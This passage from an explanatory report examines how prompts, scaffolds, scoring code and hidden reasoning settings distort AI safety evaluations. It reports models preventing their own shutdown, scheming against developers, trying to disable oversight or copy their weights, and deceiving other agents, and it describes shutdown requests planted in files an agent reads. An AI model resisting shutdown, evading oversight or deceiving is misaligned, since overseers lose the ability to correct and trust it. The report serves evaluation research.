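In map-reduce, the model splits a multiple-choice question into sub-questions and usually leaves out the answer options. Gringras traced the text through the scaffold and found option labels in at most 4% of the sub-questions. The step that combines the results still receives the original question and its options, but it relies on work done without the options. The apparent drop in safety might therefore have come from a change in the test's format.

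To see how much format matters, Gringras gave five of the models 220 questions in two forms, multiple choice and open-ended. A program checked the multiple-choice letters, and a judge model scored the open-ended answers. In the revised paper, the results are:

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
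| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

MMLU scores fell when the questions were open-ended, probably because a model may recognise the right answer in a list without being able to recall it. On the safety tests, an open-ended reply lets a model give a balanced view or explain that the text does not settle the question. The format also changed which model ranked as least sycophantic, from GPT-5.2 in multiple choice to Claude Opus 4.6 in open-ended answers.

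*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras's account from early 2026, gave the multiple-choice BBQ score as 83.0%, which made the difference 16.2 points. The corrected difference is less than a third of that, but it still matters for published scores because they often come from one format. The public leaderboard HELM Safety, for example, runs BBQ as forced multiple choice at temperature 0, according to AIMS Lab's *BBQ*.

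A lenient judge could also explain why the open-ended scores were higher. The early account argued that a lenient judge would have raised the two control scores as well, but the judge had different instructions for each benchmark and could have been lenient on bias and strict on facts. The control on AI facts was also small, with 10 questions and 100 answers in each format, so the difference between 77% and 76% is a single answer. The early account reported 18 further checks with no failures, but the revision no longer gives an overall tally of passes and fails. It explains that several of the checks were carried out by an AI model that was not blinded to which answers it was auditing, and that no person independently reviewed its verdicts.

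In the early account, the loss under map-reduce was a format effect. The main evidence was a version of map-reduce that passed the answer options to every sub-question. On a sample of BBQ and TruthfulQA questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.0% when asked directly, 75.0% with ordinary map-reduce and 87.5% with the options restored. Restoring the options recovered 12.5 of the 14 lost points, or 89% of the loss. The share recovered was 73% for Mistral, 64% for DeepSeek and only 40% for GPT-5.2.

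The revision withdraws the claim that these percentages separate a format effect from a reasoning effect. Restoring the options also changed the instructions for each sub-question, so the recovery has more than one possible cause. The early account also argued that map-reduce made no difference once both sides used the same format. But in that experiment every call received the full question, including any options, so it could not have shown what happens when the options disappear.

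Lost information is still the most likely explanation for much of the drop. Asking models to reason at length without splitting the question changed their scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points, so longer reasoning alone does not cause the loss. In another small test, on 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 28 points with Gringras's map-reduce but only 4 with a version built in the LangChain software that shows the model the original question at every step. It is unknown how much of the loss would remain on open-ended tasks, which have no answer options to lose.

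Whatever its cause, the drop is real for a company that uses map-reduce on multiple-choice questions, but it does not show that splitting up tasks makes models less safe in general.

### Scoring bugs that looked like findings

Gringras also ran small tests with commercial agent software and nearly reported a false result. On the questions about AI facts, two packages, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, scored 48 points apart. The scoring program searched each reply for a single capital letter as the answer. CrewAI's prompts produced one-letter replies, which the program read correctly. The OpenAI package produced long replies, often opening with phrases such as "I can determine that", and the program took the pronoun "I" as the chosen option. After Gringras restricted the search to the letters A to E, the gap fell to 15 points, which still came from differences in how the replies were formatted.

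A second bug made it look as though agent software greatly increased bias. On BBQ, no model in any of the packages chose "unknown", the right answer when the text is ambiguous, because the program that loaded the questions had left out the answer options.

Gringras found both bugs by reading the raw prompts and replies. Statistical checks would not have caught them. The study reanalysed its main data in 384 ways, varying nine choices such as which benchmarks to include, but every reanalysis started from the recorded answers, so any mistake in how a program read them would remain.

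Even a reasonable scoring rule can greatly change one model's score. Llama 4 often discusses several options before it settles on one. When the scorer took the last valid letter instead of the first, Llama's BBQ score in one setup rose from 76.7% to 93.0%, while the other models' scores barely changed. How unreadable answers are scored also matters. ReAct lowered Gemini's multiple-choice safety score by 1.6 points when such answers counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when they were left out.

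An early version of the paper scored the refusal test by searching replies for typical refusal phrases, although the preregistered plan called for a judge model. The phrase search suggested that scaffolds made DeepSeek 14.2 points worse on borderline requests, but the judge model showed a 3.6-point improvement. Gringras checked five exploratory findings this way, and the phrase search would have created, reversed or overstated four of them.

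### Can one overall score rank the models?

A study of five models and four benchmarks is too small to show whether combining benchmarks into one safety score would give stable rankings. Gringras estimated how well a model's overall position would hold up with other benchmarks and scaffolds, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. The early account gave a figure of exactly 0 and presented this as proof that no overall score could be reliable. The revised interval is too wide to support that claim, since it covers both a useless score and a very good one. Gringras projected that even a study with 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds would reach only about 0.5.

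## System prompts and findings of shutdown resistance and deception

Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025) reported that some of OpenAI's models prevented their own shutdown to finish a set of maths problems. In a reply published the same month, *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind reported that the behaviour disappeared in a similar test with clearer instructions. The dispute is about how much of such a result comes from the model and how much from its prompt.

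### Palisade's shutdown experiments

In the test, a model works on an isolated computer and runs a command to get each new maths problem. Partway through, a notice warns that the computer will shut down the next time the model runs the command. The model can allow the shutdown and leave the set unfinished, or prevent it and carry on. In Palisade's first experiments, OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs.

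Those runs included no instruction about what to do in a shutdown. When Palisade added "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI reasoning models still prevented the shutdown in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time they were given the instruction. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without the instruction.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade later tested 13 models in a fuller paper, whose results Thorstad (2026) summarises in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction in the user's message to comply with shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told that the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction took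 priority over "literally any other instruction".

The position of the instruction also affected the results. Some readers suspected that the models gave it little weight because it was in the user's message, so Palisade moved it to the system prompt. Although OpenAI trains its models to put the developer's instructions ahead of the user's, the models Palisade tested then prevented shutdown more often, and Palisade could not explain why.

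Palisade made two further changes to the prompt to test for something like self-preservation. Replacing "allow yourself to be shut down" with "allow the machine to be shut down" lowered the rate of shutdown resistance for o3 but not for the other models. Telling the model that the computer held its only copy, and that it would "never run again" after a shutdown, raised the rate substantially for every model tested. Palisade warned that the models had probably recognised this scenario as fiction.

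### The reply from Google DeepMind

Rajamanoharan and Nanda built their own version of the test from Palisade's published transcripts and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on it 1,000 times under each set of instructions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to ask for the next problem, which triggers the shutdown.

| What the model knew | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice | 7% |
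| A shutdown notice may come, and it should comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models had received two conflicting requests, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and that it was unclear which took priority. They also found signs in Gemini's written reasoning that it interpreted the notice as part of a puzzle. These signs appeared in 33% of the non-compliant runs without an advance warning and in 89% of the much smaller number with one.

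The strict rule also counts a model as noncompliant if it tries to submit its answers early or save its work before the shutdown, so the 7% figure does not mean that Gemini resisted shutdown 93% of the time. In some runs, Gemini issued no command at all because it treated stopping as the way to comply. The clearer instructions changed both the order of priority and the explanation of how to comply, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

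### What each explanation predicts

Unclear priorities are one possible cause of the behaviour. Another is that training has given the models a strong pull towards finishing tasks, and a third is a drive to survive. Each of these predicts different results when the prompt changes:

| Change | Unclear priorities | Pull towards the task | Survival drive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown even if the task is unfinished | Little resistance | Some may remain | Some may remain | Grok 4 at 67%, codex-mini at 47% |
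| Shutdown overrides everything else | None | Little or none | Some may remain | 0% for three models with DeepMind's wording, 2% for Grok 4 with Palisade's |
| Shutdown comes after the task | None | None | Resistance remains | 0% for three models |
| The shutdown is permanent | No change | No change | More resistance | More in Palisade's test, still 0% in DeepMind's |

The evidence gives the least support to a survival drive as the explanation. Three models that could have resisted shutdown after finishing their work never did, and the threat of replacement made no difference when instructions were clear. A reader of Palisade's post found something similar after rewriting the prompt so that the model earned points for allowing a shutdown when told of one. Adding the "never run again" line to that version did not noticeably raise the rate of resistance. A weak preference for survival could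 still exist, since the same line did have an effect when the instructions were less clear.

In the discussion under its post, Palisade called a survival drive "merely one hypothesis", and mostly not a good one. But it disputed that unclear instructions fully explained the results, because several models had still resisted after it clarified the instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own setup, confirmed that these worked less well than their own prompts, and took this as more evidence that small differences in wording matter.

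That answer makes the ambiguity explanation hard to refute. If an instruction counts as unclear only because the model did not follow it, no result could count against the explanation. Most people would easily understand "even if you have not completed the task", yet codex-mini prevented shutdown in 47% of runs with that instruction. Palisade also asked models to repeat their instructions and report what they had done. Some copied the instruction correctly and then reported doing the opposite, which suggests that they had not misread it, although a model's account of its own behaviour is often unreliable. Ambiguity alone fits all of these results less well than a tendency to keep working on the task, which a sufficiently forceful instruction can override.

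BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, an independent one-week student project, supports both Palisade's and DeepMind's measurements. It used Palisade's code to test o4-mini with the instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000. It never resisted in another 100 runs that used wording in DeepMind's style.

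As with repeated refusals, a model that shows no resistance in n runs could still have a true resistance rate as high as about 3 ÷ n (at 95% confidence). This upper limit is 3% for BlueDot's 100 runs, 0.6% for DeepMind's 500 and 0.3% for its 1,000.

The two sides also disagree about what it would mean if models resist shutdown because they are trying to finish the task. Critics commenting under Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post argued that a shutdown gets in the way of almost any goal, and that developers cannot write an exception into the prompt for every harmful shortcut. The other side replied that if plain instructions can control a model's goals, the problem is much easier than with a model that carries its own goals from one task to the next. The experiments do not settle this, because every wording that worked mentioned shutdown explicitly. Thorstad adds that the experiments cover only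 one task, in which continuing to work harmed nobody.

### Shutdown requests in 2026 models

The newer *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) covers models from 2026, but it measures whether they obey a request to stop, not whether they tamper with a shutdown mechanism. It inserted shutdown requests into recorded sessions of agents doing software work and examined the next response. It tested seven models on 150 tasks or sessions, each with six wordings of the request in ten positions, for a total of 63,000 tests.

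An agent that reads "terminate immediately" in the middle of a task can't be sure who wrote it. It could be the operator, or it could be text that an attacker has planted. In the main experiment, the system therefore named a trusted operator and gave the agent a way to check the request's signature. An earlier run had neither. Biyani and colleagues also planted requests in files and database results that the agent read during its work, where the correct response is to ignore them. The results on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2 were:

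| Model | Did not stop, with signature check | Did not stop, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

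Without the signature check, Claude Fable 5 appears to resist shutdown in almost a quarter of cases. But it also ignored 31 of the 32 planted requests, and it stopped every time when the check was used. Much of its apparent resistance may therefore have been caution about unverified text. Gemini 3.1 Pro appears far more obedient without the check, but an attacker could have halted it most of the time. The run without the check tested only one position per task and wording instead of ten, so its rates are less precise.

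The wording of the request also greatly affected compliance. Without the check, 31.1% of responses on Terminal-Bench 2 did not comply when the request said the agent had used 95% of its token budget, compared with 3.1% when it said a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt. Both requests told the agent to terminate immediately. In the main experiment, Kimi K3 responded to one budget warning by deciding to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget", apparently treating the order to stop as a deadline.

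Clear authority did not remove all non-compliance. In replays of real developers' sessions, 1.4% of responses did not comply, and about 61% of those came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of these cases probably result from how responses were scored. Biyani and colleagues found that in 18.5% of the non-compliant responses they examined from these sessions, the agent agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. In other responses, the agent put the unfinished task first, as the models in Palisade's test seemed to do.

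### Goal wording in tests of scheming

The same question had come up earlier in tests for scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal that a model's developers or users do not share. In December 2024, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that five leading models were capable of scheming. In a typical test, the model received a goal, discovered that its developers wanted something else, and had an opportunity to secretly work against them.

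Many of the prompts stated the goal very strongly. In an example from OpenAI's safety report on o1, the system prompt makes the model a traffic manager that must put public transport first. The prompt includes the sentence "Nothing else matters" and an instruction to achieve the goal at all cost. OpenAI said it used this wording mainly to test whether the model was capable of scheming.

People who repeated the numbers could easily lose sight of that purpose. Willison (2024) quoted a passage from the report in which o1 tried to switch off an oversight mechanism in 5% of cases and to copy its weights over a replacement model in 2%. The passage does not mention whether the prompt contained the strong wording, so a reader could easily assume the figures describe o1's ordinary behaviour.

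Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) compares three versions of the prompt. The first states a goal and adds that nothing else matters, the second only states the goal, and the third, used in a single task, gives no goal. Apollo tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and the version Anthropic released. The two schemed at about the same rate with the first prompt, but the released version schemed about half as often as the early snapshot with the other two. An evaluator who used only the first prompt would have missed this improvement.

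Apollo originally expected the strong wording to override a model's own tendencies, so that the test would measure only capability. It no longer thinks the test separates capability from propensity. If one model schemes in 70% of runs and another in 30%, the second may be just as capable of scheming but less inclined to do it. Apollo considers only the version without a goal to be a clean measure of propensity.

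*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair et al., 2026) varied the goal across 400 scenarios. Somewhat older models such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet schemed in 22% to 32% of runs when the prompt contained no long-term goal. Adding such a goal, for example making sure the company keeps using the model, raised the rate to between 74% and 81%. Threatening bad consequences for failure without adding a goal raised the rate by only 2 to 8.5 percentage points.

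The effect of the goal is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models had schemed in it when the prompt contained a long-term goal and a hint to pursue it, so they selected scenarios in which such a goal tends to produce scheming. They also define scheming as covertly pursuing an objective beyond the user's immediate task. The prompt assigned such an objective, so an agent that followed instructions met half of the definition, though it still had to act covertly to count as scheming.

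The judge model may also have labelled too many runs as scheming. Compared with human labels, its accuracy and precision were both 83.03%, and its recall was 100%. These figures are possible together only if the judge labelled every run in the comparison as scheming, including the 17% that the human labels did not count as scheming.

### Deception when others know that someone has a secret

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, November 2026) assigns no agent a deceptive role, and adding one fact changes the results. In the experiment, four AI agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth most to an agent that has the room to itself. An agent that chooses the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. Only one agent, the informed one, knows which room is the death room. In each condition, eight leading models each played the informed agent in 49 games, for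 a total of 392.

In the standard version, the agent that knew the location of the death room deceived the others in 73% of games. When the prompt told all the agents that one of them knew the location, without saying which, the rate fell sharply for six of the eight models. It dropped from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5, but stayed high for Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. Casey and colleagues think the rate fell mainly because the other agents pressed the informed one to speak up.

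A different addition, telling the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal, lowered the rate substantially only for Claude Opus 5, from 100% to 76%. More serious wording therefore doesn't always have a larger effect. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) found a similarly small effect in software work, with passive deception at 64.3% under neutral prompts, 62.6% with an offer of reward and 65.2% under pressure. Active deception changed more, rising for some models and falling for others.

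In the standard version of *Four Bridges*, GPT-5.6 Sol was deceptive in 90% of games and GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from the same family, in 6%. In the version where the agents knew that one of them was informed, both models disclosed the room in every game. Comparing the models on only one version would give a result that is correct for that version but misleading about the other.

The results also depend on what counts as deception. Casey and colleagues count staying silent while another agent heads for the death room, although the prompt describes the information as secret and asks each agent to maximise its own score. Grok 4.6 mostly deceived by staying silent, whereas Claude Opus 5 usually proposed the death room to another agent. Telling the agents in the prompt that someone was informed reduced deception in this broad sense, but the number of games classified mainly as false statements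 about a room or about the agent's own knowledge rose from 1 to 42. In nearly all of these games, the agent denied having the information.

### When a prompt effect is an artifact

With Palisade's first prompt, which didn't mention shutdown, o3 prevented shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. This result is useful because many real prompts probably don't mention shutdown either. But reporting 79% as o3's general rate would be misleading, because a short instruction lowered the rate to 2% in the later paper.

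A general rate would be an average over the prompts that people really use:

general rate = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …

A model's general rate of deception depends on how often each kind of prompt occurs in real use. Claude Opus 5 deceived in 100% of games under one *Four Bridges* prompt and 18% under the other. If the two situations were equally common, its general rate would be 59%. If the first made up a tenth of real cases and the second made up the rest, it would be about 26%. The experiment does not measure how common each situation is, so it supports the two separate rates but not an average. The same is true of the shutdown tests, whose prompts were not drawn from real use.

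One clear case under one prompt is enough to show that a model is capable of scheming. The strong wording in Apollo's tests is legitimate for that purpose, but using the resulting rate to predict what users will encounter is a problem. Even for a claim of capability, it helps to know how many prompts the researchers tried, because behaviour that appears under only one wording in 200 is less worrying than behaviour that appears under the first one tried.

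A real result can also be mislabeled. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique by researchers at UK AISI, argues that many scheming tests lack a control condition that would separate scheming from following instructions. It describes a hypothetical model that is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. Nobody would see a threat to humanity if the model wavered between the two, yet the paper considers this formally equivalent to wavering between finishing a task and shutting down. A suitable control would keep the conflict between instructions but replace the shutdown with something harmless. If the model ignored the harmless request just as often, the result would be about conflicting instructions in general, and calling it "shutdown resistance" would be misleading.

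Evaluators need to know the whole prompt even to make a claim about that prompt alone, but a provider may add system text that they never see. Sampling settings may be hidden too. Casey and colleagues ran their eight models through OpenRouter with each provider's default sampling settings, which OpenRouter does not disclose. They therefore could not report the exact configuration behind their results or guarantee that a later run under the same model names would use it.

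## Reasoning settings the evaluator cannot see

In August 2025, *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, 2025) showed that GPT-5 was receiving instructions that its API users had not written. Willison asked the model for the current date without sending a system prompt, and it answered correctly. A model's weights can't contain the date of a request, so OpenAI must have supplied it. When Willison added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the correct date in French, so the new prompt had not replaced the hidden one. An evaluator who reported that GPT-5 ran with no system prompt would have unknowingly been wrong.

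Another user, Tommy Hughes, got GPT-5 to print what looked like the hidden text. It included the date, a target answer length of 3 on a scale of 1 to 10, and the line "Juice: 64". Willison could not reproduce this but thought it was probably accurate, because similar text had leaked from ChatGPT before. When he asked GPT-5 about its "oververbosity", a word from the leaked text, it answered about 3 out of 10. OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed the text or explained "juice", which users believe is the number that the reasoning effort label stands for.

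### From a label to an amount of reasoning

Users have since posted other values. One set comes from a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, and another from TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests new tools for effort control and conversation branching*, which describes a menu that OpenAI was trying out in ChatGPT. None of these numbers has official confirmation:

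| Where | Claimed "juice" values |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, API | 64 (effort level not stated) |
| GPT-5.1, API | none 0, low 16, medium 64, high 256 |
| ChatGPT menu | standard 18, extended 48, max 200 |

The 64 in the GPT-5 text would fit a request at medium effort, which is that model's default. If the numbers are right, each step from low to high multiplies the value by four, and ChatGPT's "standard" is close to the API's "low". But nobody outside OpenAI knows the unit, so a value of 256 may not produce four times as much reasoning as 64.

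Anthropic is more open about the mechanism, though it does not publish the amounts either. Its guide *Steering thinking* explains that the effort value is "rendered into the prompt", so the model reads it. Another guide, *Effort*, calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The same level produces different amounts of reasoning on different tasks, and at medium effort Claude may skip reasoning on a simple question. UK AISI notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models may also use no reasoning tokens on prompts they treat as easy, even at higher levels.

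Other text in the prompt can also change how much a model reasons. Anthropic tells developers that adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message suppresses reasoning, and that the effect can depend on the exact wording. A harness whose template asks for a brief answer may therefore reduce a model's reasoning while the log still shows a high effort setting.

A harness that works with many companies' models must also translate its own reasoning effort levels into each company's. UK AISI's Inspect accepts seven levels, from "none" to "max". For Mistral's reasoning models, it turns everything from "minimal" to "max" into "high", because Mistral offers only "high" and "none". For DeepSeek V4 Pro, Inspect sends both "medium" and "high" as "high", and DeepSeek's servers currently run "low" requests at high effort as well. Someone who tested that model at low, medium and high would run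 the same configuration three times and might conclude that effort has no effect.

Even setting reasoning to "none" does not always switch it off. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5 always reason, so Inspect leaves the setting out and the model runs at its default level. The same happens with open models served through Groq or Ollama, which do not accept "none".

### Defaults that change between models and products

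Many evaluators leave the effort setting alone. They then get whatever default the company has chosen, which can change when a new version comes out:

| Upgrade | Older model's default | Newer model's default |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | medium | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 | reasoning off | reasoning on, high effort |
| Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | high | medium |
| Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 | low | high |

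OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1 for developers* reports the change to "none". An evaluator who ran the same script on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 would have compared a model that reasoned with one that did not, and could easily have attributed the difference to OpenAI's training. Checking UK AISI's table of defaults would not have helped, since it lists GPT-5.1 as medium. Claude Sonnet's default changed in the opposite direction. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide to using Claude on Amazon's cloud, warns that a request with no thinking setting runs without reasoning on Sonnet 4.6 but with reasoning on Sonnet 5.

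Setting the level explicitly solves only part of the problem. Anthropic calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5, so "high" does not produce the same amount of reasoning in both. The company advises developers to test several levels on each new model instead of reusing an old setting.

Defaults differ just as much between companies. Kimi K3 reasons at "max" unless the user lowers the setting, OpenAI lists medium as the default for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Mistral's models do not reason unless the user asks. Comparing these models "at default settings" reflects what their users get, but it is a poor way to tell which model has the better weights.

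Published scores often come from settings that few users have. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives launch results at high reasoning effort, although the API default was medium. For the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI also told GPT-5 in a short added prompt to check its solutions thoroughly. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a system that sent some questions to a reasoning model and others to a model without reasoning. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes high effort as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. A reader who assumes the launch results describe the product will therefore overestimate it.

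### What a summary or a token count can reveal

The most direct check would be to read the reasoning, but the large companies mostly hide it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that the API returns the exact number of reasoning tokens and, on request, a summary of the reasoning. For Claude 4 models, a separate model writes the summary. AWS's *Extended thinking* notes that the summarizer's instructions may change, and the number of tokens a developer pays for does not match the number visible in the reply. If the summaries become shorter from one month to the next, the model may be reasoning less, or only the summarizer may have changed.

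A token count is more solid evidence, but it is hard to interpret for a single reply. If a request set to "high" uses 900 reasoning tokens, the provider may have applied high effort to an easy question or low effort to a hard one.

Average token counts over a fixed set of questions work better. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks AI models, ran GPT-5 through eight evaluations at every effort level and found that "high" used 23 times as many tokens as "minimal", so a mix-up between those two would be obvious from the totals. Comparing token counts would also catch a router that failed to pass on the effort setting. This method would be less reliable for neighbouring levels or new questions, and it can detect a provider's change to what "high" means only if the evaluator has kept counts from an earlier run.

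Reasoning token counts can also explain otherwise puzzling results. In the forum thread *Reasoning_effort: "none" is not being respected (gpt 5.1)*, a developer describes asking GPT-5.1 for eight replies with reasoning set to "none" and a limit of 100 tokens each. All eight came back empty, and the usage record showed 800 reasoning tokens, so reasoning had apparently used up the entire limit every time. This is one user's report of one request, but a test that detects refusals by their wording would have counted all eight empty replies as compliance.

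### Epoch AI's mislabelled GPT-5 runs

A bug in Epoch AI's benchmarking code ran GPT-5 at medium effort but labelled the results as high effort, according to Aigazine, which cites a tweet from Epoch. With the bug fixed, GPT-5 scored slightly better at high effort than at medium, but both scores were about 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one number.

Before the fix, anyone who used these results to compare the two levels was comparing medium with medium. An early set of Epoch's scores may show this. AI World's *GPT-5 leads in key math reasoning benchmarks* (2025) reported that GPT-5 at medium effort had the highest score of any model tested on a set of competition problems, 87.2%, although the data also included GPT-5 at high effort. Extra reasoning would normally help on such problems, but two runs at the same level could easily finish in either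 order. The bug may not have affected those runs, however. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* now gives the model 91% on the same benchmark.

The tie at 150 is weaker evidence than it looks. The index has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* specifies that the fixed GPT-5 score is for medium effort. Medium effort therefore scores 150 by definition, and the only finding is that high effort scored close to that.

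An average over dozens of benchmarks can hide large gains on a few, so Aigazine goes too far in concluding that developers can probably use medium effort without losing capability. OpenAI found that reasoning above the low level added little on simple retrieval from long texts but added several points on questions about scientific charts. The error from mislabeling a run's reasoning level also depends on which levels are confused. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5 at minimal effort was only about as capable as the older GPT-4.1, so a run at "minimal" labeled "high" would have badly understated GPT-5's capability at high effort.

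In this case the mistake barely changed the overall score. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the same mistake would make a model look less capable than it is, and the label "high" would suggest that the evaluator had already tested near the upper limit.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, became worse for many users in March and April 2026 without any change to the models' weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes:

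| Change | In effect | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 |

Claude Code sends an effort value to Anthropic's API with each request. Anthropic lowered the default value because at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In its own tests, the lower value gave slightly weaker results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on the default, and the company reversed the reduction after five weeks. The change did not affect the API, so an evaluator who tested Opus 4.6 through the API in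 March would have missed the drop in quality that Claude Code users reported.

The bug deleted the record of the model's earlier reasoning, which Claude Code normally keeps in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, to save money when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, but the software deleted it again on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users noticed that it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug got past code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. A typical benchmark would not have exposed it either, since few leave an agent idle for an hour halfway through a task.

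The third change was a line in the system prompt that limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, and only one evaluation showed a drop, of 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company does not name the evaluation or make clear whether it means three percentage points. Many benchmarks are too noisy to detect a drop that size.

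Anthropic's staff and tests did not at first reproduce the problems users reported. The changes had started on different dates and affected different groups of users, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the public version of the program, and to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it edits the system prompt.

These effects were all on coding quality, and Anthropic reports no safety results for the same weeks. A research group testing Claude Code for deception or sabotage in February, mid-March and early April would have tested a different configuration each time under the same model name. Whether its results would have changed depends on how reasoning affects such behaviour.

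### Reasoning on and off in the 2025 cross-test

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. It usually tested the Claude models with reasoning on, and sometimes also with it off.

OpenAI tested for scheming with 13 agent scenarios it had designed with Apollo Research, running each one 100 times. In one, the agent gets access to a restricted tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, then finds that using it would lead to a far better result. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming. Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning on than off, and o4-mini, another reasoning model, did about as badly. Since each company's highest and lowest rates both came from reasoning models, OpenAI concluded that there was no consistent pattern.

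The result for Opus 4 is the most useful here because it compares the same model with and without reasoning, but it comes from only 13 scenarios. A model that schemed every time in one scenario and never in the other 12 would average 7.7%, so a single scenario can produce most of the difference between two settings. OpenAI also developed nearly all of the scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller reasoning models, which makes comparisons with Claude less reliable.

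Results on harmful requests were just as mixed. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by asking how people did something "in the past". The reasoning models all resisted well, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not reason, complied more often. But these two models were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the difference. OpenAI reviewed many of the apparent failures and judged that most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models came from errors by the automatic grader, which tended to misclassify polite redirections as compliance.

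In another test, the model played a maths tutor who must guide a student without giving away the answer, while the student tried to persuade the tutor to reveal it. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did far better than Opus 4 with reasoning on. Those two runs differ in model as well as reasoning setting, but OpenAI's summary also reports one scenario of this type in which the Claude models in general did better without reasoning.

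Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models gave a similar result. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that the reasoning model o3 behaved most robustly of OpenAI's models, while o4-mini, also a reasoning model, was among those more willing to help with misuse, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

A model may also work out during its reasoning that it is being tested. OpenAI found passages in the reasoning of both o3 and Opus 4 that described the scenario as a likely test or trap. If a higher effort level lowers the measured rate of deception, part of the improvement could come from the model recognising the test, and that part would not carry over to ordinary use.

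### When the decision to refuse is made

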